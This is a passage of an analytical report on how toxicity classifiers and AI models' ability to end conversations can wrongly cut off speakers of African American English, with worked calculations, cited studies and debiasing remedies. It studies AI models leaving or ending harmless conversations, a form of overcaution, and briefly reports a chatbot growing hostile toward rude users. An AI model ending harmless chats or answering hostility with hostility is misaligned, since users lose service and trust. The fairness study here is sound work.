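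The conversations should range from friendly to frustrated to truly abusive, because a model may be right to leave an abuser but would be wrong to leave Denise. Some should be conversations that no sensible model would leave. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses 59 innocuous prompts from BailBench as such a control.

Suppose researchers ran 1,000 pairs of frustrated but harmless conversations and got these invented results.

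| | Stays in standard English version | Leaves standard English version |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in AAE version | 940 | 10 |
| Leaves AAE version | 30 | 20 |

The model left 5% of the AAE conversations and 3% of the standard ones. Both versions had the same outcome in 960 pairs, so the difference comes entirely from the other 40, where the model left only the AAE version 30 times and only the standard version 10 times. If dialect had no effect, those 40 should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time, so this result would be good evidence of a dialect effect.

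It is difficult to decide how the user should respond to the model's replies. Mehta's program sent the next message regardless of what Claude said, which keeps the two versions comparable but makes the user seem to ignore the answers. Researchers could also set the assistant's replies in advance, but Ensign and colleagues found that models leave more often when they continue another model's replies. A second language model could play the user and respond naturally, but then the two conversations might differ for reasons unrelated to dialect.

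How the exit is presented also matters. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five prompt formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, including the freedom to leave a distressing interaction. In the models that gave usable answers, 87.6% of the variation between models depended on the combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4% would have remained if the format changed. A test of whether dialect affects a model's decision to leave should therefore use the real product's wording, and preferably several other wordings.

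Comparing rates of rare exits requires very large samples. If a model wrongly left 0.02% of conversations in standard English and 0.06% of those in AAE, 10,000 pairs would produce about two exits in one group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With open models, researchers can use fewer conversations by measuring the probability that the model assigns to leaving at each turn, as Ensign and colleagues did with their well-being check. They can then compare the two versions of a conversation even when the model stays in both.

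## How a small gap in flagging becomes a larger gap in ended conversations

Nobody has published how often AI systems end conversations by dialect, but for a product that ends chats by counting flagged messages, we can calculate the effect of a gap in false flags. The rates here are invented unless a source is named. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in group A and 2% in group B, a ratio similar to several that researchers have measured between dialects on Twitter.

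### One flag or three

The strictest rule ends the chat at the first flag. A harmless message from group A has a 99% chance of passing, so the chance that 30 in a row pass is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The other 26% of harmless conversations end wrongly. In group B, 0.98³⁰ is 55%, so 45% end wrongly. Both rates are unacceptably high, although the ratio between the groups falls from 2 for flagged messages to about 1.7 for ended conversations. In long enough chats, nearly everyone in both groups would be cut off and the ratio would approach 1.

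More forgiving rules end a conversation only after several flags. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) lists ending a session after repeated policy violations among the methods that production systems often use. The table shows how often harmless conversations of 20 messages would end under such rules. It assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a false flag on one message doesn't make a false flag on the next more likely.

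| Flags needed to end the chat | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 33.2% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.71% | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.004% | 0.060% | 14 |

Each extra flag the rule requires makes wrongful endings much rarer but roughly doubles the ratio between the groups. If the false flag rate is p, the chance that the classifier wrongly flags three given messages is p³. A 20-message conversation contains 1,140 sets of three messages, so the chance of at least three false flags is roughly 1,140p³. Doubling p multiplies this by 2³, or 8. In general, if one group's false flag rate is r times the other's and the rule requires k flags, the ratio of wrongful endings approaches rᵏ as the rates get smaller. The ratio here is 7 rather than 8 because the estimate counts a conversation with four or more flags several times, and group B has more of those.

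*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proved a more general version of this for decisions made in stages, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire. If one group's chance of passing each stage is a fixed multiple of the other's, multiplying those multiples gives the ratio between the groups' chances of passing every stage. A third flag is like passing a third stage, except that passing counts against the user. The proof requires the second multiple to hold among people who passed the first stage. For flags, this means that group B's rate must still be twice group A's among users who already have a flag.

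Users in group B are far better off with the three-flag rule, even though it raises the ratio of group B's wrongly ended conversations to group A's from 1.8 to about 7. Out of 10,000 harmless conversations in each group, the one-flag rule ends 3,324 in group B and 1,821 in group A, a difference of 1,503. The three-flag rule ends 71 in group B and 10 in group A, a difference of 61. An operator who reported only the ratio would make the better rule look worse. Reporting only the difference would hide that most of the remaining mistakes affect group B.

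### When the same error repeats

Independence is a poor assumption for dialect. Denise will probably use "boy" and "trippin" again, and they'll raise her score every time.

In the extreme case, the classifier wrongly flags every message from 1% of the users in group A and 2% of those in group B, and never wrongly flags anyone else. The false flag rates are still 1% and 2%, but the number of flags required no longer matters, because anyone who gets one false flag soon gets three. The rule therefore wrongly ends 1% of group A's conversations and 2% of group B's. The ratio is back to 2, but wrongful endings are ten times as common in group A as with independent errors, and nearly three times as common in group B.

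Real errors probably lie between these extremes, and the gap in ended conversations can be larger than in either. Suppose that one in ten users in group B writes heavily in dialect and has a false flag rate of 11%, while the rest have group A's rate of 1%. Group B's average is still 2%.

| How group B's false flags are spread | Harmless chats ended by the three-flag rule |
|---|---|
| 2% for every user | 0.71% |
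| 11% for one user in ten, 1% for the rest | 3.9% |
| 100% for one user in fifty, 0% for the rest | 2.0% |

In the middle row, the heavy dialect users lose 38% of their harmless conversations, while the rest of group B loses 0.10%. Group B's overall rate is about 39 times group A's, although its false flag rate is only twice as high. Group B's average also does not show who is affected, since most of its members lose harmless conversations no more often than people in group A.

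Equal false flag rates don't guarantee equal treatment. If both groups had a rate of 2%, but errors were independent across messages in one group and repeated on every message of a conversation in the other, the three-flag rule would wrongly end 0.71% of the first group's conversations and 2% of the second's. An audit of single messages would show no gap. More generally, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Composition* that combining fair classifiers doesn't necessarily produce a fair system, and that components that look unfair can sometimes be combined into a fair one. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) found in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that when people can drop out between stages, the unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and naive auditing can miss it. Their work concerns individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people,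 rather than rates for groups, but in both cases an operator has to measure ended conversations as well as flagged messages.

The dialect studies described earlier report error rates per tweet, not per person, so they don't show how strongly false flags cluster on the same people. To measure that, researchers would need many messages from each person.

Errors can also repeat because of a conversation's subject. In a demonstration by Ghimire, toxic-bert gave "That Muslim guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.90, and 0.68 when "Christian" replaced "Muslim". Someone discussing a news story about a Muslim man may use the word "Muslim" in every message, whatever their dialect. But the subject, unlike a dialect, usually changes in the next chat.

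Speakers of some dialects may also need more messages to finish the same task because the chatbot misunderstands them more often. Suppose group B needs 30 messages for a task that takes group A 20. If errors are independent, the three-flag rule then wrongly ends 2.2% of group B's conversations, about 22 times the rate in group A.

A system can end a chat without flagging any single message. Mishra and colleagues propose scoring the conversation as a whole, which can cross a threshold even when each message looks acceptable. Their system is meant to catch people who, for example, extract forbidden instructions piece by piece, and it doesn't measure rudeness. Suppose an operator applied the idea to abuse by adding up toxicity scores and ending the chat when the total passed 5. If every message got the average score that toxic-bert gave the speaker's dialect in Ghimire's test (0.279 for AAE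 and 0.148 for standard English), the AAE speaker would be cut off at the 18th message and the standard English speaker at the 34th.

### How many endings are deserved

Most conversations contain no abuse, so even a low rate of wrongful endings can produce more wrongful endings than correct ones. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is abusive in each group, and the three-flag rule catches 90% of those. The table shows the results for 100,000 conversations from each group if errors on harmless messages are independent.

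| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Abusive conversations ended | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless conversations | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Harmless conversations ended | 100 | 706 |
| Share of endings deserved | 90 of 190 = 47% | 90 of 796 = 11% |

An ended conversation is therefore moderately good evidence of abuse in group A and very poor evidence in group B. If the classifier always repeats its errors, the share of ended conversations that deserved to end falls to 8% in group A and 4% in group B.

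If group B made up a tenth of all users, it would account for 32% of ended conversations and 44% of wrongly ended ones, despite behaving no worse than group A.

These shares depend heavily on how common abuse is. If one conversation in 100 were abusive instead of one in 1,000, 90% of endings in group A and 56% of those in group B would be deserved. The gap between the groups would remain, but the rule would be much easier to defend.

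### How often people swear at chatbots

In November 2026, several news outlets reported that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) is among those that attribute the figure to a new report by the analytics company Searchable. Searchable analyzed 8 million messages sent to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT between September 2025 and September 2026, according to the Ukrainian news story *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал). It didn't ask people about their habits, although some of the coverage calls the report a survey.

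NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes the report as finding that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words Americans typed or said to chatbots were derogatory. If we assume that messages average 20 words, that is about one derogatory word every 26 messages, which would give a classifier that reacts strongly to swearing plenty to flag.

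But the measure counts swear words and slurs, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a toxicity classifier. Teo's delighted "Bitch, you did NOT have to go this hard" would add to the total unless Searchable screened out friendly uses. The 33% also isn't the share of conversations that are abusive. Someone who swore once in a year counts the same as someone who swore daily, so sustained cruelty must be much rarer than that figure.

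Surveys that do ask people about their behavior have very different results. Heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports that 6% of 1,005 respondents told Bitkom, a German industry association, that they had insulted an AI bot. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* covers a survey by the company Tidio, which found that most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once and that users are often polite and rude in the same conversation. Swearing isn't always insulting, and people may not remember or admit either, so the three figures don't necessarily conflict.

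Searchable found that men used 33% more derogatory language than women, and in Bitkom's survey 9% of men and 3% of women admitted to insults. A perfectly accurate rule against insults would probably end more of men's conversations than women's, so a difference in ended conversations doesn't by itself prove that a classifier is biased.

### When a false flag makes someone angry

The calculations so far leave out users' reactions to being flagged. Many products warn people before ending a chat, and a person warned for nothing may well swear in reply. That reply really is rude, and a classifier will probably score it higher than the message that caused the warning.

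Searchable's results make this plausible. According to the Taiwanese news report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), 52% of hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood a request. Another 8% came after it had refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. A wrongful warning combines a misunderstanding with a lecture. Lectures may be much less common than wrong answers, so the 8% figure doesn't show that they rarely provoke people.

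The chatbot may make things worse. Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University found that ChatGPT could become more hostile when people did, though it was less impolite than they were (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI replied that the study used GPT-4o, a model it no longer offers. Swearing also seems unlikely to get the original problem fixed, which can leave the user with a reason to stay angry. According to 24 Канал's account of Searchable's data, users got a problem fixed by the end of the conversation in 31% of complaints with swearing and 41% of calm ones. Rudeness may lead to worse help, or people may swear more over problems that are hard to fix.

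Suppose the first false flag triggers a warning that angers the user, and each of their remaining messages then has a 10% chance of being flagged, whichever group they belong to. The three-flag rule now ends 4.9% of group A's conversations and 9.3% of group B's, compared with 0.10% and 0.71% without the anger. The ratio between the groups falls from about 7 to about 2, because only the first flag depends on the group, but the difference grows from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

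Anger also makes the mistake harder to discover. If Denise answered a warning about her flyer with a string of insults, a reviewer who read only her last few messages would probably agree that the chat should end. Under the definitions above, whether she deserved that ending is no longer obvious, because the abuse is real but the classifier's error caused it. Reviewers need to start with the first flag to see that error.

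### Flags that follow the account

The three-flag rule protects people partly because the count resets with each new chat. If an operator kept the count on the account and never let flags expire, users would eventually reach three through chance errors alone. The table assumes that errors are independent and that users don't get angry.

| Harmless messages sent | Group A users with three flags | Group B users with three flags |
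|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10% | 0.71% |
| 100 | 7.9% | 32% |
| 500 | 88% | 99.7% |

A user who sends ten messages a day would reach the third flag after an average of 30 days in group A and 15 days in group B. By 500 messages, the share of users penalized is nearly the same in both groups, but only because it includes almost everyone. Letting old flags expire, or counting them as a share of all messages, would prevent this for users with average error rates, but it would help much less for someone whose dialect produces a false flag in one in nine messages.

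Anthropic's rule on cruelty to Claude, for example, could depend on a user's history. To act on repeated cruelty across several chats, a company needs a record of the earlier chats, and it matters whether that record contains confirmed abuse or unreviewed flags.

An earlier flag can also affect how a system judges the next message. Bower and colleagues describe a similar loop in mortgage lending, where lenders use credit scores to help decide who gets a loan, and those decisions affect later scores. A chatbot with memory could create such a loop if it saved a note that a user is hostile and read the note at the start of each new chat. The next time Denise teased it about a wrong date, the note could make it more likely to take the joke as an insult, and it might then save that misreading as further evidence of hostility.

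## Who bears the cost of a wrongly ended conversation

When a conversation is wrongly ended, the user can lose a minute or a month's benefits, depending on what they were doing and whether they can do it another way. It also harms others who speak the way the user does, the business that installed the chatbot, and sometimes the people whom abuse detection is meant to protect. Nobody seems to have measured these harms directly for ended chats. The closest evidence comes from social media removals, a shopping assistant that gives some customers worse answers, and companion apps that changed or shut down.

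### Four settings

Denise can restart her consumer chat at once, paste in the names and the date again, and carry on with her flyer. A coding session is harder to replace. If a programmer has spent two hours on a bug with an assistant, the files are still on the computer, but the record of what they tried and why it failed is in the closed conversation. The assistant may also have stopped halfway through a change, leaving a program that no longer runs.

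People using a customer-service or benefits chatbot can't take their question elsewhere, because only the shop or benefits office can look up their order or decide their claim. If the benefits office has no staff answering the phone, someone whose chat ends the day before a deadline may lose a payment.

A user whose account is suspended loses access to every conversation, including old ones they may need, and the loss grows with each day of the suspension.

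The table uses invented recovery times and the three-flag rule from the previous section, which wrongly ended 10 of every 10,000 harmless conversations in group A and 71 in group B. The last row shows the case where each ending also suspends the account for a week.

| Setting | Loss per wrongful ending | Group A's total | Group B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 71 minutes |
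| Coding session | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 36 hours |
| Benefits chatbot, then an office visit | 4 hours | 40 hours | 284 hours |
| Account suspension | 1 week without service | 10 weeks | 71 weeks |

Group B loses about seven times as much as group A in every row, so the ratio doesn't show how serious the problem is. An operator could reasonably ignore the problem in the first row but would have to fix it in the third.

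### Being called abusive

The notice on Denise's screen also accused her of abusive language. Such an accusation hurts in any setting, and restarting the chat doesn't undo it. Ensign and colleagues raise a similar worry about models that leave conversations over "gross" topics. Many of these topics are normal bodily functions, and a model that leaves when they come up could make users feel ashamed for no reason. Someone whose ordinary way of talking ends the chat could feel the same shame.

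Being treated unfairly because of how they speak would also be familiar to many speakers of African American English (AAE). *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) cites research showing that AAE speakers earn less and face discrimination in housing and the courts. It describes a Louisiana case in which a suspect asked for a "lawyer, dawg", and an opinion from the state's Supreme Court treated this as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog". Mayworm and colleagues argue that unequal treatment on a platform harms marginalized users beyond the loss of the removed content, because it repeats what they face elsewhere. They also describe how users form their own theories when a platform doesn't clearly explain a removal. Denise would have to do the same, because her notice didn't name a word or a rule.

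Researchers who study robots have also considered unwanted endings. Elin Björling and Laurel Riek's 2022 paper on designing for exit classifies the ways people's interactions with robots end and, according to Ensign and colleagues, discusses the emotional impact of an exit the person didn't want. *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026), a case study of a companion robot at the end of its product life, notes that companies often design the start of such a relationship carefully but give its end far less attention.

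*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyzed posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions. In a random sample of 500 posts, 50 discussed an event that had ended or badly disrupted the writer's connection to a companion. People who had ended the connection themselves showed more closure. Those who thought the change was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. Even a justified ending could hurt. Several users called Character.AI's ban on minors, a safety measure the researchers support, "absolute hell".

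These people had lost a companion or found it badly changed, and those who post about it are probably the most upset. Denise wouldn't grieve over losing a flyer, but if a companion app used an abuse classifier, a false flag could cut off someone attached to the chatbot. A new chat with no memory of the old one would be a poor substitute.

### What happens to the group

The best evidence on who loses access to online services comes from social media. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 Americans whether a site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". The table shows the share who said yes, with the comparison group in brackets.

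| Group | Content removed | Account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender (cisgender) | 46% (26%) | 19% (10%) |
| Conservative (moderate) | 34% (25%) | 21% (10%) |
| Black (white) | No significant difference | 16% (10%) |

The gap for Black users was clear only in account removals, the heavier penalty. All three gaps in account removals remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, income, education and the other characteristics they asked about. But the survey relied on self-reports, and people can disagree with a removal that was correct.

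Haimson and colleagues analyzed a second survey, of 207 people who were transgender, Black or politically conservative, about content that sites had removed. Of 66 transgender participants, 14 reported that a site had removed content as "adult" although it seemed to follow the site's rules, and one of them had lost several pictures of cats. Of 100 Black participants, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice. Conservatives' removed posts more often clearly broke the rules. Of 70 conservatives, 14 had posted misinformation, such as false claims about Covid-19, and one had stated hatred for LGBT people.

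The researchers judged the removals only from participants' descriptions, and they disclose that they are all politically liberal, which could have affected which removals they considered deserved. However, a Tech Policy Press research review, *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship*, is consistent with their findings. It found little evidence that platforms disproportionately moderate conservatives because of their views. For chatbots, a list of ended conversations sorted by group wouldn't be enough to show whether they were ended fairly, so someone would have to read the conversations.

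Haimson and colleagues also recount a press report about automated account penalties, which are closer to what an AI company might use. In 2019, researchers at Facebook found that a proposed moderation system for Instagram would be 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts automatically than white users'. Their superiors stopped the research, and the company later introduced a similar set of rules without testing it for racial bias. The research shows that a company can measure such a gap before launch, though the 50% figure doesn't show how many of those accounts had broken the rules.

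#### Changing how one writes

People who expect a machine to misread them change what they write. According to news reports that Haimson and colleagues cite, Black activists on Facebook used slang, emoji and hashtags to get posts about racism past its algorithms and moderators. They also kept back-up accounts and set up a system to tell one another who had been suspended and for which posts. Other users don't have to do this work.

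Unlike the activists, who were disguising a subject, Denise would have to give up a way of speaking. With the invented word weights used earlier, her message scored 0.83. Removing "boy" alone would have lowered the score to 0.79, just under the limit, and removing just "trippin" or just "damn" would also have worked. But she doesn't know which word to cut, so her safest option is to write everything in standard English. She would then have to check each sentence before sending it, which would take up time the chat was supposed to save.

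Switching to standard English doesn't always bring better service, either. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, answers to instructions in AAE or Singlish were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text than answers to standard English instructions that stated the user's identity. They were also less sanitized, especially on politics and religion. Only a one-line instruction was in dialect, so this is weak evidence about whole conversations, but it counts against any general claim that models serve dialect speakers worse.

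Some people will stop using the service without complaining, which makes them hard to count. Losing them could also make the classifier worse. If a company trains its next classifier on its users' messages, and the people it wrongly cut off have left or switched to standard English, the new data will contain fewer harmless messages in AAE. A shortage of harmless examples also made a classifier of Wikipedia comments treat the word "gay" as toxic.

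### What the business loses

A business that wrongly cuts off a customer may lose a sale, or pay for a phone call that the chatbot was supposed to replace. Harvey and colleagues' audit of Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, suggests how this could happen without anyone at the company noticing. They took questions that Amazon suggested or shoppers asked, and used software to rewrite them in AAE and four other varieties of English. They also made versions without capitals or punctuation and with typing errors, and entered all 720 prompts by hand.

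Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to those in standard English. Many of these errors occurred because AAE and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a particular product included the verb, Rufus got it wrong 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the verb was missing, it searched for other products instead of answering 69% of the time (25 of 36).

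Those 36 prompts were variants of a handful of questions, so 69% is a rough figure, and real AAE speakers may phrase their questions differently from the software. The audit measured wrong answers, not ended chats. But a shopper who asks about one jacket and gets links to several others has to ask again, and repetition and frustration can lead to an ending. Harvey and colleagues think training Rufus to handle such common patterns could improve its service dramatically, so Amazon would have a commercial reason to do so.

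A business may find it harder to discover wrongly ended chats than wrong answers. If its reports count every ended chat as a case of abuse stopped, losing good customers will look like success. A business that rents its chatbot from another company may not control the threshold for ending a chat. If the provider suspended the business's whole account over one customer's messages, all the other customers would lose the service.

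A shop has some reason to look for these mistakes, because its customers can buy elsewhere. A wrongful ending does the most damage at a benefits office, but the financial pressure to fix the chatbot is weakest there because claimants can't choose another office.

### The people abuse detection should protect

An abuse classifier that never flagged anyone would treat all dialects equally, but it would not protect anyone from abuse. *Drawing from justice theories to support targets of online harassment* (Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura, 2020) reports a survey of 573 Americans, who favored banning offenders and removing their content, and disliked the idea of mediation. Preferences varied with people's identities, but the general result gives reason not to treat every exclusion as an injustice.

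The survey was about harassment between people. In a private chat, the only target of an insult is the chatbot, so a missed insult usually harms no other person. It can harm others if the chatbot is in a channel that colleagues share, or if it passes difficult customers to human staff, who then take the abuse. An operator has much more reason to accept some false flags in those settings than in Denise's chat about a flyer.

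Making a classifier less sensitive to a dialect to reduce false flags can also harm the people who speak it because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, the system will miss more of the abuse within that community. They argue that the same communities tend to suffer from both errors, and cite documented cases in the Global South where platforms sometimes failed to moderate at all and sometimes censored harmless posts over keywords. They acknowledge that this claim is mostly an inference, since studies of false flags and of missed abuse usually looked at different populations. In their own tests, only one of five systems made both errors most often in the same language.

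### When an exit may still be worth it

Most people in a consumer chat can restart within seconds, which is the simplest defense of automatic endings and a good reason not to exaggerate the harm. Restarting helps less for the heavy dialect users in the previous section's example, who lost 38% of their harmless conversations, because they would write the same way in the new chat. If each attempt had the same 38% chance of ending, about one task in 18 would be cut off three times in a row. In a coding session, the user would also have to explain the project again. On a benefits line, restarting helps only if the claimant can get through the second time, and a suspended user can't restart at all.

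Another defense is that some users are abusive, so an operator has to weigh justified endings against wrongful ones. In the earlier example, the three-flag rule ended 90 abusive conversations in group B and 706 harmless ones, or nearly eight wrongful endings for each justified one. If a user loses a minute to each wrongful ending, group B loses about eight minutes for each abusive conversation the rule stops, which many people would accept. If a user loses four hours, group B loses about 31 hours, which would be hard to justify even to protect a human employee from insults. The office could also protect its staff in other ways.

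Suspending a user seems easiest to defend when they have been cruel in many separate conversations, since closing one chat hasn't stopped them. But mistakes also do the most harm in these cases, and a classifier that misreads a dialect will produce the same record of repeated offenses for someone who speaks it.

If insults can harm a model, making exits rarer could expose it to more harm. Claude stayed through all 16 conversations in which Mehta's scripts increasingly insulted it, which is reassuring for users it might misjudge but bad for Claude if it can suffer. Kyle Fish has estimated a 15% chance that Claude is conscious. On that estimate, the 90 justified endings in group B would bring relief to a conscious model in about 14 conversations on average, or one for about every 50 wrongful endings. The number of conversations with relief could be lower, because a conscious model might not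 mind insults. Nobody knows how to compare a minute of Denise's time with an hour of abuse for a model, if that is a harm, so accepting these wrongful endings might still be justified in a consumer chat. It is much harder to defend when the person loses a benefit payment.

The conflict comes partly from design, because a model can end a conversation without cutting the user off from the service. A benefits office could let the model stop replying and pass the claimant, with the conversation so far, to a member of staff or a plain web form. A misjudged claimant would lose a few minutes, and the model would no longer be exposed to insults from an abusive one. Staff would need protection from real abuse, and the office would have to pay them, an expense it may have installed the chatbot to avoid.

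## Retraining and recalibrating the classifier

Passing a misjudged user to staff reduces the harm from each false flag. An operator can also try to produce fewer false flags by changing a classifier's training labels, training method, or threshold. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on tweets and online comments. The remedies usually reduced the gap between groups without closing it, and some made another kind of error more common.

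### Better labels

Sap and colleagues found that annotators label fewer tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive when they know the likely dialect, so an operator could show annotators the likely dialect of each message. This costs little, but the dialect estimate comes from a statistical model that is sometimes wrong. The experiment also measured only the annotators' labels, not how often a classifier trained on those labels wrongly flags messages.

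In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) recommend recruiting annotators who speak AAE. These annotators would know that "trippin" is harmless, but they would still need the earlier messages to see that Denise was teasing a chatbot about a date.

If five people label each message and only one speaks AAE, the other four can outvote that person. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the vote with a model that predicts how each annotator would label a message. The operator chooses the makeup of a jury, such as one in which half the members speak AAE, and the model combines the jurors' predicted labels into a verdict. The choice of jury is explicit, but it changes the verdict only if the groups label messages differently. When members of a community disagree as much as they did about reclaimed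 slurs, two juries from the same community could reach opposite verdicts.

### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

New labels are expensive, so some researchers have tried to train fairer classifiers on the old ones. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, in which one part of a system learns to defeat another. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary uses them to predict whether it is in AAE.

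The encoder and classifier first train in the ordinary way. Then the adversary learns to detect the dialect, and the encoder and classifier adjust to make this total as small as possible:

α × (error in judging abuse) + (1 − α) × (gap between the adversary's guess and 0.5)

A guess of 0.5 means the adversary can't tell which dialect the text is in. The two steps alternate. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which weights hiding the dialect 19 times as heavily as detecting abuse.

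On the Founta dataset, the false flag rate for the "abusive" label on AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On the Davidson dataset, the rate for "offensive" rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labeled only 49 AAE tweets in that test set harmless, so the rise amounts to about two tweets, but the rate also rose slightly on a much larger set of AAE tweets that the researchers assumed were harmless. Annotators had labeled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set abusive. When dialect and abuse overlap this closely in the labels, a classifier can hardly be trained to ignore dialect without also losing its ability to detect abuse.

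Even on the Founta data, the adversary could still often detect the dialect, and longer training made the system much worse at recognizing abuse. Xia and colleagues also reported false positive rates only for AAE tweets, so their results don't show how much the gap between AAE and other tweets narrowed.

### Filtering and relabeling the data

Zhou and colleagues compared three other approaches on the Founta dataset. One was to train on only the third of the tweets that a classifier found hardest to learn, because easy tweets are more likely to contain a shortcut, such as a swear word that predicts the label. Another was to train the main classifier together with a small model that saw only the estimated dialect, so that the main classifier had to learn whatever dialect couldn't explain. The researchers discarded the small model after training.

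The last approach was to correct the labels automatically, assuming that an AAE tweet and its standard English translation should have the same label. The language model GPT-3 translated the tweets after being given four examples. If annotators had labeled an AAE tweet toxic but a classifier labeled its translation harmless, the researchers changed the tweet's label. They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets' labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

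| Training method | False flag rate, AAE tweets | Black users' tweets flagged | White users' tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Trained with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of tweets only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Relabeled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

The last three columns come from a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race, and they count correct flags as well as false ones. Filtering reduced false flags on AAE but increased the flag rate for Black users relative to white users, because flags on white users' tweets fell by a larger proportion. An operator who checked only the first column would think the classifier had become fairer and miss the increase in this ratio.

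Relabeling did best on both measures, although a ratio of 1.53 is still a large gap. Zhou and colleagues advise against using their version in practice because GPT-3 was probably trained on few varieties of AAE and can add toxic language to a translation. They suggest human translations instead. Their result still supports spending money on labels before clever training methods.

Training the classifier not to rely on known words worked better than training it not to rely on dialect. Using a small model that counted swear words, this method cut the false flag rate on harmless tweets containing swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%. But accuracy on all tweets fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, a much larger drop than with relabeling.

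### When fairer training produces confident mistakes

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) tested two methods that give more weight to groups that are rare in a classifier's training data. Each group consisted of online comments that mention a particular identity, such as Muslims or white people, regardless of who wrote them. Reweighting multiplies the weight of each comment in a rare group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest error.

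Reweighting and Group DRO both improved how the classifier ranked comments. With ordinary training, a toxic comment that mentioned no identity outscored a harmless one mentioning white people 78% of the time. This rose to 88% with reweighting and 87% with Group DRO.

The same methods would have been harmful in a system that ends chats when scores are very high. The share of harmless comments mentioning white people that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4% with reweighting and 9.3% with Group DRO. For comments mentioning gay people, it rose from zero to 6.4% with reweighting and 3.2% with Group DRO. Reweighting lowered the average score of these harmless comments but pushed a minority of them close to 1. The percentages are rough because the test included only 276 comments about white people and 129 about gay people. Even so, an operator should measure false flags at the threshold it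 will use.

### Moving the threshold

Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining the classifier. Ghimire argues that a neutral-looking threshold does more harm than the biased score, because the threshold turns a difference in scores into a difference in treatment.

A raw score is a total like Denise's 1.6, before the formula turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the raw scores of group A's harmless messages follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Group B's dialect shifts the curve for its harmless messages 0.27 higher. Abusive messages average 3 in both groups, also with a spread of 1.

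| Threshold | False flags, group A | False flags, group B | Abuse caught in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 for both | 1% | 2% | 75% |
| 3.09 for both | 0.1% | 0.24% | 46% |
| 2.33 for A, 2.60 for B | 1% | 1% | 66% |

Raising the threshold for everyone makes false flags much rarer, but the ratio between the groups' false-flag rates grows from 2 to 2.4. A bell curve thins out faster farther from its center, so the same shift of 0.27 produces a larger ratio at a higher threshold. Most people in group B would still prefer a threshold of 3.09 to one of 2.33, because they would get about an eighth as many false flags. However, at 3.09 the classifier misses more than half of the abuse.

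A separate threshold of 2.60 removes the gap and catches more abuse than 3.09 does. Under the earlier three-flag rule, wrongful endings in group B would fall from 0.71% of harmless conversations to 0.10%. If each abusive conversation contains five abusive messages and errors are independent, the rule would end about 77% of abusive conversations, down from about 90%. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, the change would spare about 600 harmless ones and let about 13 more abusive ones continue.

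How much abuse a separate threshold for group B would miss depends on whether the dialect also raises the scores of abusive messages. If abusive messages in group B averaged 3.27 instead of 3, the common threshold of 2.33 would catch 83% of them, compared with 75% in group A. Raising group B's threshold to 2.60 would then make its rates of false alarms and missed abuse equal to group A's, so the separate threshold would only correct for the dialect's effect on the scores. An operator can check whether the dialect has this effect by scoring abusive messages in both dialects.

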